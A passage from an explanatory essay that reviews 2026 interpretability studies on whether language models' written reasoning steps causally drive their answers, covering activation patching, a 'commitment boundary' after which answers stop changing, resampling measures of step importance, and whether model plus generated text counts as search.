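Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with chains of lookups about invented names. For example, if Ann's teacher is Bo and Bo's neighbour is Cy, a model asked for the neighbour of Ann's teacher should write "Bo" and then answer "Cy". They replaced the activations at "Bo" with those from a run in which the teacher was someone else. If the model uses what it wrote, it should name that other person's neighbour.

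When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the activations at a name in the written steps of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of tests, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. Editing the text of the name changed the answer as predicted in 88.2%. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. However, patching the original fact in the prompt succeeded only 83% of the time, so part of the gap may come from the limits of patching. A model with 1.7 billion weights relied on its steps less, and its score fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains.

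Longer reasoning contains many steps that seem to make no difference to the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, interrupted three reasoning models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had made the model much more confident. Usually one sentence produced a large jump in confidence, after which the answer stayed the same. They call this point the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%.

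In many cases, gpt-oss-20b went straight from having no answer to its final one, which looks more like calculation than search. In others, it first favoured a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. The chains of thought in this second group were more than twice as long as those in the first.

After the boundary, the models often wrote doubts and checks that left the answer unchanged. This is partly a result of how Scalena and colleagues find the boundary, because a check that overturned an answer would normally fall before it. A check that finds no mistake can also still be useful. When they changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's text before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. But *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading finished reasoning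 mainly follows any explicit statement of the answer. Some answers may therefore have changed because the edits altered a stated answer rather than the steps towards it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each reasoning step by restarting the model 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a suggestion that the set-up might contain an error changed nothing, but a similar suggestion about the coordinates of one point exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability of the correct final answer from about 52% to 94%. Consequential steps were fairly rare, and other language models could not reliably identify them by reading the text.

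Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length, helped a small Qwen3 model mainly by producing more responses that were likely to succeed from the first step. They conclude that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began, but this doesn't follow, because each restarted run includes all the reasoning still to come. A search program that always finds the solution has a 100% chance of success before it examines its first candidate. Forcing an immediate answer, as Scalena and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the model already has the answer.

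### Where the system ends

Whether a language model searches depends on whether "the model" includes the text it generates. The network and its text together sometimes meet the strict definition of search, even if no single pass does. This happens when the network writes an answer into the text, identifies a fault in it at a later step, and then writes a different answer. Du and colleagues cite Levy and colleagues, who suggest treating a chain of thought as part of the computation's state, stored outside the network, rather than as a report on that computation.

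| What "the model" includes | Candidates | Evaluation | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the layers | Several rhyme words active together in Haiku | None identified | Not established |
| The network and the text it has written | Answers that it proposes and may later drop | Later steps, including checks | In some cases |
| The network and a program that samples many answers and keeps the one with the best score | Complete answers | The program's score | Yes, even if no single answer involves search |

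The written text belongs inside the system's boundary when changing it changes what the network does next, as it usually did in the lookup experiment. Text that only accompanies an answer that is already determined can be left out. The weights still matter in the larger system, because they determine which steps the network proposes and how it responds to a failed one, but they don't store the record of what it has already tried on a particular problem. If someone deleted a failed attempt from the text and the network then tried the same approach again, that would be good evidence that the search depended on the written record.
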